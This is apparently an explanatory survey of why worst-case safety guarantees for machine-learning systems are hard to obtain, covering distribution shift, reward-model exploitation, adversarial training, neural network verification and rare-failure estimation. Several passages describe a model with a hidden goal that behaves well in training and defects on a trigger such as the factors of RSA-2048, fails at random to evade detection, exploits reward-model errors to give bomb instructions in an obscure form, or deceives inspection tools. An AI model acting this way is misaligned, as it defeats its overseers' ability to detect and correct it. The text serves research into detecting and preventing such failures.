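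The developer can estimate d from unlabelled scans from both hospitals, at least if the hypothesis class is not too rich, but estimating λ also requires labels from B, which the developer may not have. If doctors at B call certain growths tumours that doctors at A call harmless, no hypothesis can have low error at both hospitals, so λ is large even if the scans look similar.

For deep networks, d is also a problem, because a network flexible enough to fit random labels can probably recognise B's scans from traces such as the scanner's noise pattern. If so, the class contains two networks that agree on every scan from A and disagree on every scan from B, so d is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

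A vacuous bound does not show that a network will fail at B, but experiments provide evidence that networks do fail in this way, and unpredictably. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained groups of networks that differed only in their random seed, which determines details such as the starting weights. Within a group, the networks scored almost the same on the standard test, but their scores diverged on data that differed from the training data, such as corrupted photographs or retinal images from a type of camera absent from training.

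They call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test score do not determine which of many different networks the developer will get. The hospital table shows how this can happen. Getting every older-scanner image wrong instead of right raises the risk by only 0.009 at A, but by 0.409 at B. One network's good record at B is therefore weak evidence about the next network from the same training procedure.

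A natural response is to keep retraining the model. Online learning is the study of systems that receive feedback after each decision and adjust before the next one. Its guarantees bound regret, the system's total loss minus that of the best single hypothesis in the hypothesis set H, chosen with hindsight. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard algorithm that takes a weighted vote among the hypotheses has expected regret of at most √(T ln|H| / 2) after T decisions. With 1,000 hypotheses and a million decisions, the bound is about 1,860, or less than 0.002 per decision.

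This bound holds for every sequence of inputs, so it is a worst-case guarantee, although only on a total over the whole sequence. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues that this type of guarantee is sufficient when the stakes of each decision are low. The system performs badly for a while after each shift, then learns from the new data and recovers, so the total harm stays small. No comparable theorem covers ordinary deep networks, but he considers the evidence consistent with their adapting about this well.

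The bound does not limit when the losses occur. If a system's regret is 1,000 below the limit, it could get the next 1,000 decisions wrong without violating the guarantee, and one of those mistakes might make further retraining impossible. Similarly, UK AISI says that online training can counteract dishonesty caused by distribution shift, but is not a complete solution where one dishonest answer could cause serious harm.

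### Errors that fall where they do the most harm

An error rate does not determine which decisions are wrong. Suppose a system makes a million decisions, 100 of which are critical, and gets 100 wrong. If the errors fall at random, the expected number of critical errors is 0.01. But all 100 errors could fall on the critical decisions.

Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, therefore suggests studying importance-weighted accuracy. One way to write it is to give each input x a weight w(x) for how much an error there would matter, and to use

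weighted risk(h) = average of w(x) × loss(h, x)

If an ordinary error has a weight of 1 and a critical one a weight of a million, the 100 random errors have an expected total weight of about 10,100, while the 100 badly placed errors have a total weight of 100 million. The weighted risk is at most the largest weight times the ordinary risk, but with a weight of a million this bound is too loose to be useful. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 guarantees only that the average weighted error per decision is at most 100.

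It is reasonable to assume that errors occur at random for an image classifier with a noisy camera, but not for a system whose errors people are looking for, as they do when they search for jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training. UK AISI adds that even if its research on debate succeeds, learning theory will usually guarantee success on only a fraction 1 − ε of cases, where ε is small. The theory treats the remaining failures as random draws from the data distribution, but a sufficiently capable model might be able to choose which cases it fails on.

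Hubinger describes how a model with a goal of its own could behave well in training and misbehave only when it detects a sign that training is over, such as a later date. The sign can be something no tester can produce. In an example from Christiano, the model misbehaves only when an input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring contest. The factors are easy to check by multiplying them, but nobody knew them when Hubinger wrote. The average error in training would be zero because the sign would never appear there.

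If the model cannot tell training from use, it loses most of this advantage. Suppose its goal is to fail at least once in use, and a failure in training would end its chances. According to Hubinger, it might then fail at random, with a small probability at each step. If it chooses the best probability for this goal and passes training, its chance of failing in use is m/(n + m), almost the same as for the accidental failures above. But it is difficult to make training and use indistinguishable, particularly to a model that is looking for differences. A later section discusses models that recognise tests. Even without such differences, a model could concentrate its failures on inputs that are visibly important.

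Training's preference for networks with short descriptions, which helps explain good generalisation, might also prevent it from producing such a model, since representing a hidden goal and waiting for the right moment should take extra bits. Demski replies that nobody knows how to prove this. A network that predicts human text already has to represent goals, plans and much of the world, so it may be able to reuse those representations. A short piece of added code might also turn any well-behaved network into a treacherous one.

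If 1,000 more bits were enough to add a hidden goal and a trigger to the 29,000-bit network of the previous section, the gap guaranteed by the description-length bound would rise only from 0.100 to 0.102. A difference this small gives no confidence that training would avoid the longer network.

### How optimisation finds errors in a reward model

Errors can occur where they do the most harm even when the model has no hidden goal. Developers often train language models by reward learning. They train a reward model to predict how highly people would rate an answer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known version. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) asked when a low error in the reward model guarantees good behaviour by the system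 trained on it.

At each step in their setting, a system in state s takes an action a, receives a reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state. For a chatbot, the state is the prompt, the action is the whole answer, and there is only one step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return J is the expected sum of its rewards, in which each step counts γ times as much as the step before it, with γ below 1. The theorems use three quantities:

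- The data distribution D gives the probability of each state–action pair in the reward model's training data.
- The error is the average difference under D between the learned reward and the true reward R, divided by the range of R.
- The regret of a policy is (highest possible J − its own J) / (highest possible J − lowest possible J), so it is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst.

Regret here compares a policy with the best possible policy, whereas in online learning it compares a total loss with that of the best hypothesis in hindsight. Fluri and colleagues call D safe, for a given error ε and regret L, if every policy that is optimal under any reward model with error at most ε has regret below L.

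Their first result is encouraging. If D gives every state–action pair some probability, it is safe for a small enough ε. A sufficient condition is

ε < ((1 − γ)/√2) × (range of J / range of R) × (lowest probability in D) × L

The condition is hard to meet because the error it allows is proportional to the lowest probability in D, which is at most one in a million when there are a million state–action pairs. The factors involving γ and the two ranges multiply to at most 1/√2. For a regret limit of 0.1, the error must therefore be below about 0.00000007. Fluri and colleagues prove that the condition is tight to within a factor of √2. A chatbot has far more than a million possible answers, so the condition would require an even smaller error.

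If the developer fixes ε in advance, many distributions are unsafe. Suppose some policy has a regret of at least L, and all the state–action pairs it visits have a total probability below ε under D. A reward model could give those pairs the highest possible reward and be correct everywhere else. Its error would be below ε because the pairs are so rare in the data. But the bad policy would be optimal under this model, which gives it the highest reward at every step.

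Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Its reward model learns from the training data to score refusals highly and harmful answers poorly. A harmful answer can take many forms, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some forms will be very rare in the data. The reward model could score a rare form highly with almost no increase in its training error, and the chatbot could then learn to answer in that form.

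If there are 1/ε bad policies with no state–action pairs in common, every data distribution D is unsafe. With 100 such policies, for example, their probabilities under D add up to at most 1, so at least one has a probability of at most 0.01. Collecting more data on one policy leaves a smaller share for the others.

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving far from the original language model. If ε is small enough, this kind of penalty guarantees lower regret than the original model's, unless that model was already optimal for the true reward with the penalty included. But Fluri and colleagues prove that, for a fixed ε, RLHF remains unsafe if every prompt has a bad answer that the original model is sufficiently unlikely to give. They expect this to be common because a language model gives most possible answers a tiny probability. They also derive exact conditions for safety without a penalty,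 but checking them requires the true reward, which the developer does not know.

### How pessimistic to be

These theorems cover every reward model with a low enough error, no matter how unlikely training is to produce it. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and they leave open how many real failures of RLHF have this cause. They describe their results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. Bounds that cover every hypothesis in a class have generally been poor predictions, because they must also hold for networks that memorise random labels.

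A guarantee can also look pessimistic because it bounds the wrong quantity. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) considers methods that align a model through repeated rounds of training. Existing guarantees allow their regret to grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds, although the methods work remarkably well in practice. Kang attributes the mismatch to the usual definition of regret, which combines the performance lost while the model is still learning with the performance lost to the randomness that training deliberately adds for exploration.

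Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues that people have several distinct reasons for assuming the worst and often confuse them. An opponent may be searching for flaws, or most of the available options may be bad. A cryptographer assumes that an eavesdropper reads every message because a method that works under this assumption also works under milder ones. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely may still work on unusually bad scenarios because extra effort makes the most difference there. When many failures are possible, each can be unlikely while it is still likely that at least one will happen. Plans also tend to go worse than expected.

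These reasons justify different conclusions. If half the networks that training could produce are safe, and nothing favours the unsafe ones, the developer has an even chance of getting a safe one. If an opponent is looking for a flaw, one may be enough. Underspecification resembles the case without an opponent, because the developer can train ten networks and count how many fail at hospital B. The reward-learning theorem is closer to the case with an opponent, because training the chatbot amounts to searching for answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. Whether the search can find an overrated answer matters more than how rare such answers are. A researcher's decision to work on bad scenarios, by contrast, is not evidence that they will happen.

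### One missing guarantee or several

Alignment researchers also disagree about whether the lack of worst-case guarantees is a single problem. Much of the dispute concerns mesa-optimisers, trained models that search for ways to achieve some objective. Inner alignment is the problem of making that objective match the one the developers trained for.

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (Cohen, 2021), a proposal for limiting what mesa-optimisers can do, Hubinger attributed most of the existential risk from AI to the lack of worst-case guarantees for methods such as deep learning. He wanted to define inner alignment as that problem. A critic replied that this would merge different problems, because networks fail on new inputs even when they contain no mesa-optimiser, and a mesa-optimiser could be a problem even for an ideal learner. Hubinger agreed that the lack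 of guarantees has other causes, but said that inner alignment was the cause that worried him most.

Demski sees the core problem of inner alignment as the lack of an argument that a trained model will not do something catastrophic. He thinks researchers spend too much effort blocking particular stories about how a dangerous model might arise, since blocking one story does not provide that argument. He also distinguishes ordinary statistical problems, which concern averages and long-run frequencies, from rare catastrophic errors, which he thinks require new concepts. Hubinger disagrees about the value of blocking these stories. He thinks the problem is that the inductive biases of real training methods will probably favour dangerous models, so a method that removes the known reasons to expect this would be real progress.

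Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, separates dangerous hypotheses by how they cause harm. If one acts through the system's intended outputs, she expects that an algorithm with proven guarantees and a good enough prior could contain it. She thinks a separate solution is needed for hypotheses that bypass the intended inputs and outputs, perhaps through a security hole.

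A guarantee about outputs applies whatever the cause of an error. Demski notes that a strong enough guarantee of generalisation would rule out a sudden betrayal as well as an honest mistake. The cause matters when a developer tries to obtain the guarantee, because retraining on new data may fix an honest mistake without revealing a deliberate error. Kosoy's distinction also shows a limit of these guarantees, since a guarantee about the outputs for every input does not cover harm caused by something other than the outputs.

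### Asking only for acceptable behaviour

No system could be right about every possible input, so a worst-case guarantee can only rule out some kinds of failure. Christiano distinguishes benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it cannot handle and performs badly or erratically. An attacker may be able to exploit this, and the damage may be serious, but the errors do not systematically serve a goal opposed to what people want. In a malign failure, the system remains competent but pursues an unintended goal. Christiano thinks that eliminating benign failures in the worst case is neither necessary nor possible, but that eliminating malign ones may be possible.

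The boundary is not always clear. A system might predict what people want and then search for the plan that best satisfies the prediction. A small mistake in the prediction, harmless in itself, would then direct a capable search towards the wrong goal. The cat-emoji answers arise in a similar way, when a chatbot learns to exploit a small error in the reward model.

Hubinger adopts Christiano's idea of acceptable behaviour, which has to meet two conditions. First, people should be satisfied with a model that always behaves acceptably and also performs well on average. Second, requiring the model to always behave acceptably should not make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable, as is doing nothing useful. The hospital's computer agent behaves acceptably if it leaves a fault unrepaired or calls an engineer, but not if it deletes the records and their backups.

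With this division, an average-case guarantee is enough to rule out an agent that calls an engineer every time, and only the ban on catastrophe has to hold in the worst case. The division also makes importance weights manageable. If the worst acceptable error is ten times as bad as an ordinary one, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 keeps the average harm per decision to at most 0.001 times that of an ordinary error, even if every error is of the worst acceptable kind.

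Christiano hopes that the ban on unacceptable behaviour will be comparatively easy to satisfy because a system can stay well clear of any irreversible action. For example, a model that never deletes files without permission does not need to identify which ones are expendable. Hubinger points out that adding a penalty for unacceptable behaviour to the training loss again gives only an average guarantee, which holds only without distribution shift. Researchers have instead looked to formal verification and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause failures.

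It may also be impossible to separate catastrophic failures from the rest of the task. Whether one wrong character in a program matters can depend on everything else in the program. A programming agent could also make a thousand changes, each acceptable by itself, that together open a security hole. An overseer who judged each change separately would miss the hole, but judging the whole project requires checking far more at once.

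## Why a guarantee over every input is so hard to get

A guarantee against catastrophe has to hold for every input, and there are too many inputs to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, there are about 10^140 possible prompts of just 30 tokens. Developers can instead search for inputs that cause failures, try to prove that none exist, or estimate how common they are.

### Searching for failures

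In adversarial training, an adversary (a person or a program) looks for inputs on which the model fails. The developer trains the model on those inputs with the correct answers, and the adversary then attacks the new version.

Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, which often give a wrong answer after a change to the image that is too small for people to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a minimax problem:

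min over θ of [ average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x an image, y its label and L the loss. S is the set of allowed changes, for example all those that alter each pixel by at most a fixed amount. The inner maximum is the adversary's search for the most damaging change to a given image, and the outer minimum is training. If the average in the formula were zero, practically no image from the data distribution would have an allowed change that fools the network, but this guarantee would not cover images unlike the training data.

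Nobody knows how to compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network in reasonable time. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by starting from a random allowed change and repeatedly adjusting the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. They repeated this search from 100,000 starting points for each of several images. The searches ended at many different changes, but the losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other attacks relying only on the gradient of the loss would do little better, but acknowledged that a much more damaging change might exist that their searches had missed. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks correctly classified more than 89 percent of MNIST digits and 46 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs.

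A search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist. Christiano gives an example in which finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, so an adversary that searches a thousand times longer finds only about ten more. If the system is tested a thousand times more thoroughly in deployment than it was by the adversary, about ten failures that training missed will appear. Some failures are beyond any feasible search, such as those of a model that misbehaves only when it reads the factors of RSA-2048.

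### The price of robustness

Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images. In the experiments in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), a network also needed significantly more training examples to reach any given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy on unaltered images.

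Some of the extra data can be unlabeled. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into the ordinary error and the error from inputs that the network classifies correctly but that an allowed change pushes across the boundary between two answers. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar split and points out that measuring whether the network's answer changes does not require knowing the right answer. A hospital could therefore use scans without biopsy results to make its classifier more stable.

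Robustness can also reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that the two conflict in a simple setting, where a classifier has to output +1 or −1. One strong measurement, itself +1 or −1, is correct 95 percent of the time. Another 10,000 faint measurements each have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of only 0.05 in the direction of the right answer. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it almost always has the correct sign.

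An attacker who can change every measurement by up to 0.1 cannot reverse the strong measurement, but can move the mean of the faint ones from 0.05 to −0.05, which makes them look exactly like those of the opposite class. A classifier that uses only the strong measurement is right 95 percent of the time with or without the attack. To be right 99 percent of the time without an attack, a classifier has to follow the faint measurements in at least 80 percent of the cases where they and the strong measurement indicate different classes. Under attack, they indicate different classes in 95 percent of all cases, so this classifier is right at most 19 percent of the time.

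*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves for two simple models of the data that additional training examples can widen the difference in ordinary error between robust and standard classifiers before eventually narrowing it.

The trade-off is milder if the system only has to behave acceptably. In the example, a classifier could decline to answer whenever the strong and faint measurements disagree. Without an attack it would answer 95 percent of the time and make almost no errors. Under attack it would never answer correctly, but it would be wrong only 5 percent of the time and decline the rest.

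### An experiment with injuries in stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested whether adversarial training could make a language system highly reliable. It used a task in which failures were easy to recognise. Given three sentences of a story, the system had to add one more without introducing any physical injury to a character. A language model with 2.7 billion weights wrote the continuations, and a classifier with 304 million weights rejected those it judged to introduce an injury. A continuation that introduced an injury and got past the classifier counted as a catastrophe.

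The first classifier was trained on 166,210 labelled excerpts of fan fiction. Three rounds of attack then provided more training examples. In the first, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted, which added 1,492 examples. In the second, GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, paraphrased such passages, which added 12,514. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements, which added 4,904.

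Afterwards, contractors using the tool took 26 minutes on average to find a failure, up from 13 with the first classifier. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. The failures also tended to be less blatant. The worst sampled failure from the first classifier implied that a character had lost a hand, while the worst from the final classifier only hinted that a character's father was dead.

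Ordinary testing did not detect this improvement. Of 100,033 fresh excerpts, 2,447 were injurious, and the first and final classifiers each missed two of them. Both missed so few partly because Ziegler and colleagues set a very strict threshold, which made each classifier reject about a quarter of the harmless excerpts. These rejections hardly affected the quality of the stories, since the language model could write another continuation.

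The experiment shows that adversarial training can make failures harder to find, but attackers could still find one in half an hour. The measured times also depend on who is attacking. Members of the research team used different strategies from the contractors and constructed more blatant failures against the trained classifiers. Ziegler and colleagues called for stronger attacks and better ways of measuring very low failure rates. In *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, UK AISI considers adversarial training important for removing worst-case behaviour, but warns that it can generalise poorly and harm a model's ordinary abilities.

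### Proving that there are no failures

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has a given property for every input in a given set. Most verifiers calculate bounds on the values in each layer, starting from the inputs.

The simplest bounds are intervals. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons. The neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

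h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

output = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the developer wants to prove that the output is always below 1.5. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1. Adding these intervals gives an output between 0 and 2, which is too wide a range for the proof. The true output is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. The interval bound is too loose because it allows both neurons to equal 1 at the same time, which no input can cause. In a deep network, this looseness can accumulate from layer to layer.

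Better verifiers keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, the straight line (1 + x)/2 is never below h₁, and (1 − x)/2 is never below h₂. The output is therefore at most

(1 + x)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

which proves the property. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best tools in this annual contest have converged on linear bounds of this kind, which they calculate on graphics processors.

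When linear bounds are too loose, the tools split the problem into cases. In the example, they could treat x ≥ 0 and x < 0 separately. In each case one neuron is off and the other passes its input on unchanged, so the bounds are exact. With k neurons that could be either on or off, there can be up to 2^k cases. For 300 such neurons this is about 10^90, although good bounds eliminate most cases early.

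Theory gives a reason to expect that no verifier will be fast on every ReLU network. One of the competition's benchmarks translates logical puzzles into networks. Each puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", that must all hold. If true is 1 and false is 0, the neuron max(0, x₃ − x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 when this clause is violated and 0 otherwise. With one such neuron per clause, the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input of zeros and ones makes all of these neurons output 0. Two more neurons per variable can detect inputs between 0 and 1, so that the property being verified can exclude them.

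A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. The puzzles, known as 3-SAT, are NP-complete, so a fast method for them would also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems for which researchers have found none in decades. A counterexample is also easy to check given which neurons are on, because the network is then linear. Deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property of this kind is therefore NP-complete as well.

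This result concerns the hardest networks, but developers can train networks that are easier to verify, for example by including interval bounds in the training loss. Kaulen and colleagues describe a wide range of problems in the 2025 competition. The table gives the sizes of these problems, but the tools did not necessarily solve every case.

| Network | Weights | Inputs to cover |
|---|---|---|
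| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | Every state within set limits, described by 2 to 6 numbers |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of 5 flight measurements |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | One photograph, each colour value changed by at most 1/255 of its range |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to one photograph |
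| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | One photograph, with changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

On the regular benchmarks, which exclude the vision transformers and VGG-16, the winning tool produced 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. Verification has improved considerably. Some of the collision-avoidance problems originally took days, but the 2025 rules allowed less than two minutes for each.

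The guarantees that come closest to covering every input are for control systems with only a handful of input variables. For photographs, each proof covers only the immediate surroundings of one image. The transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, were also unusually small. Their designers had cut them to two or three layers, and the largest LLaMA2 model is nearly a million times their size. They classified only about 60 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly.

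Verification tools can also be wrong. In 2025 several gave incorrect answers or reported counterexamples without supplying them. A guarantee about the mathematical network may not hold for the program that runs it. The organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently.

### Stating what must never happen

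Even a perfect verifier needs a formal property to check. For a photograph, the property can be that the label stays the same. For an AI agent that maintains a hospital's computers, the property would have to separate catastrophic actions from acceptable ones in every possible situation, and nobody knows how to write such a property.

A benchmark for sentence classifiers in the 2025 competition shows how much a formal problem can differ from the original one. Its networks recognise, among other things, questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, so that a chatbot can answer truthfully. To make this a formal problem, its designers generated paraphrases of each question, converted each paraphrase into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around those points. A proof then covers every point in the box, but other paraphrases may lie outside it, and many points inside may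 not correspond to any sentence.

Christiano has suggested using a model of the overseer, the person or system that judges behaviour, as the specification. A catastrophe is then any output that this model would classify as catastrophic. The model could be very slow, because the developer would need it only during verification, which would transfer its reliability to a fast model. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes a similar way to formalise the event that a model writes buggy code, by asking GPT-4 whether the code contains bugs and checking whether the answer ends in "yes". A proof about this event would cover only bugs that GPT-4 detects.

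The model of the overseer also has to be trustworthy. Christiano hopes to build it up gradually through amplification, in which a person or model makes better judgements by working with many copies of an AI system. If the developer trusts a model of the person, that model can take the person's place in the team. Verification could then produce a trusted model of the whole team, which would be the starting point for the next round. Getting the first trusted model remains an unsolved problem, although restricting it to a narrow range of questions or to weaker models might make it easier.

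Christiano also suggests an approach that needs no formal specification. Listing every input and showing that the system behaves well on each would be a proof, but an impossibly long one. Shorter proofs correspond to stronger adversaries. The interval bound in the two-neuron example takes a few lines, and it amounts to letting an adversary set each neuron to any value in its interval. If this adversary cannot cause a failure, no input can. Christiano proposes giving the adversary such powers and extending the overseer's judgement to the impossible situations it could then create. He regards none of his suggestions as sufficient alone.

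Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, considered the missing specification close to a deal-breaker because verification methods typically assume unlimited fast access to the specification, while consulting an overseer is resource-intensive. Christiano replied that a specification only somewhat more resource-intensive than the model should make verification only somewhat more resource-intensive. Shah's underlying concern was the number of consultations, since he expected worst-case guarantees to need orders of magnitude more of them than training does, and the ratio to grow in more complex environments.

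Christiano answered that this depends on how demanding the property is. If almost any model can satisfy it with a small adjustment, while the main task takes nearly all of the model's capacity, verification might add little to the resources needed for training. Shah agreed that his concern would not apply in every case. They therefore disagree partly about whether avoiding catastrophe is an easy property to satisfy. Never deleting files without permission might be easy, but never helping anybody to cause serious harm probably isn't, because whether an answer is harmful can depend on what the user already knows and intends.

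### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton propose a more modest goal than proof. Given a model M, a formally specified distribution D of inputs and a test C that equals 1 for bad outputs, low-probability estimation tries to find

probability, for x drawn from D, that C(M(x)) = 1

when this probability is too small to measure by running the model on random inputs.

The experiments used language models with one, two and four layers. The "bad" output was a particular token that the model rarely predicted. For each of eight distributions of random text, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to get nearly exact probabilities, and picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few to expect even one occurrence of such a token by ordinary sampling.

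Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. If one input in 10 million triggers the event, and the new distribution makes these inputs 100,000 times as common, about 655 of the 65,536 samples will trigger it. Each of these is given a weight of 1/100,000, which gives the correct estimate of 1 in 10 million. Such a distribution is hard to find. One method adjusts the probability of each token separately, according to how much it raises the score of the target token. The other changes the text one token at a time and can find tokens that have an effect only in combination.

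The other two methods fit a distribution to the model's internal values or output scores. In quadratic logit decomposition, Wu and Hilton split the network's final internal state for each input into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token. They then combined the first part from each input with the second part from every input, as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the target token even if none of the real inputs did. The simplest method assumes that the gap between the target's score and the highest score follows a bell curve.

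The importance-sampling methods were the most accurate, followed by quadratic logit decomposition, while the bell-curve method was barely better than always giving the same answer. But importance sampling works only if it finds inputs that cause the event, so it has the same weakness as adversarial training. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a given output is infeasible, but treating the scrambled bits as random makes it easy to estimate the probability of that output as about 1 in 2^256.

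Parulekar and Liu (2026) questioned the ranking in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Before comparing the methods, Wu and Hilton had adjusted each one's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. They did this partly because their measure of error is undefined for an estimate of zero. Without this adjustment, on the same benchmark, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and quadratic logit decomposition systematically overestimated the probabilities.

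Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in stages, since a probability of 1 in a billion is the product of nine probabilities of 1 in 10. It keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats the selection until the copies produce the token. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method was the most accurate for the one-layer and four-layer models and tied for the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did best because it tends to overestimate. The heavier penalty is more relevant to catastrophes, since an estimate that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous system.

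It may be possible to estimate the probability of rare events without running any inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that passes an approximate description of a distribution through the network, much as a verifier passes bounds through it. The description is made of cumulants, which include the neurons' average values, how those values vary together, and how far they depart from a bell curve. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method estimated probabilities around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 percent. With the same amount of computation, ordinary sampling could run only 5,695 inputs, too few for a useful estimate of such small probabilities.

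These networks had random weights, and the method has good guarantees only for such networks. Wu and colleagues expect that extending it to trained networks will require information about how training shaped the weights. If the extension works, a developer could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe that never occurred during training. With importance sampling, lowering the estimate is essentially adversarial training, because the estimate comes from inputs that cause the failure. Methods based on the model's internal values could also reduce failures that no search has found.

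Wu and Hilton suggest that a developer could detect a model that is waiting to misbehave by using a distribution that gives every possible input some probability. In principle, a precise enough estimate of the probability of failure would then amount to a guarantee over every input. But if prompts are 30 random tokens and the model fails on only one of them, that probability is about 10^−140, which the estimate would have to distinguish from zero. Broader triggers, such as any mention of a later date, would be far more likely and so easier to detect. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* lists better estimation methods as an open problem. The institute is particularly concerned about systems that misbehave only in the rare cases that human supervisors will not notice.

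### Relaxing the adversary's task

An adversary that cannot produce a dangerous input may still be able to describe one. For example, it can write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing those factors. Relaxed adversarial training, which Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops from a proposal by Christiano, uses this idea. The adversary proposes a description, called a pseudo-input, and an overseer judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on inputs that fit the description.

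Christiano sets two conditions for the descriptions. The adversary must be able to easily find one on which the model behaves unacceptably, if any exist, and the model must still be able to behave acceptably on all of them. The second condition excludes descriptions such as "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone", because the failure the adversary is looking for is already part of the description.

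Hubinger replaces this exclusion with probabilities. In his version, the penalty for a description is roughly

probability that a matching input occurs in use × probability of unacceptable behaviour if it does

If the factors of RSA-2048 have a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing while the model is in use, and the model would then misbehave with probability 0.9, the penalty is 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009. A far-fetched description adds little to the penalty because the input it describes is very unlikely to appear.

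The overseer has to estimate both probabilities without being able to generate the inputs. Hubinger thinks this may be feasible because a trigger matters only if the model can recognise it, and the overseer, as an amplified version of the model, should know about the same triggers. But an overseer built from an untrustworthy model may be untrustworthy too. Hubinger suggests building it from an earlier version that the developer still trusts, from just before unacceptable behaviour first appeared. The overseer would also need tools for inspecting the model's internal workings that stay reliable even if the model tries to deceive it.

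Christiano suggests that inspection could reveal dangerous behaviour before it occurs. His reason is that training makes a model capable only by improving its performance on the training data, so whatever makes it competent at pursuing a harmful goal must also be active during training. Shah replies that inspection tools may not reveal every way a model could fail, or may not do so in a form people understand, so they add safety but don't guarantee it. Christiano also warns that repeatedly training away the problems these tools reveal might leave only problems that nobody can understand.

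In latent adversarial training, the adversary changes the values of neurons inside the network instead of the input, and the developer trains the model to behave well despite the changes. Wu and Hilton observe that this can work even when the corresponding inputs are very hard to find. For example, the adversary might activate the part of a network that recognises the factors of RSA-2048 without knowing the factors.

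The developer has to decide how much the adversary may change. An adversary with too little freedom will miss failures that real inputs could cause, while one with too much can force almost any network to do something catastrophic, as when it sets both neurons to 1 in the two-neuron example. The model then has to learn to withstand states that could never occur. UK AISI describes relaxed and latent adversarial training as possible alternatives to ordinary adversarial training, and asks whether they can reliably remove backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker has planted through the training data) and whether they protect against jailbreaks that the developer did not train on.

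### Theorems, costs and missing definitions

Two of these obstacles are theorems, but neither rules out progress. Verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks in general, but a developer needs to verify only one network and can train it to be easy to verify. The conflict between robustness and accuracy is proven for particular distributions and attacks, and it matters less if the system is allowed to decline to answer.

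Better methods could reduce the extra data, network size and search time needed, as they have for collision-avoidance networks, but however long a search runs, finding no failure doesn't prove that none exists. Low-probability estimation could measure how likely failures are long before anyone can rule them out, though it too gives an estimate rather than a bound.

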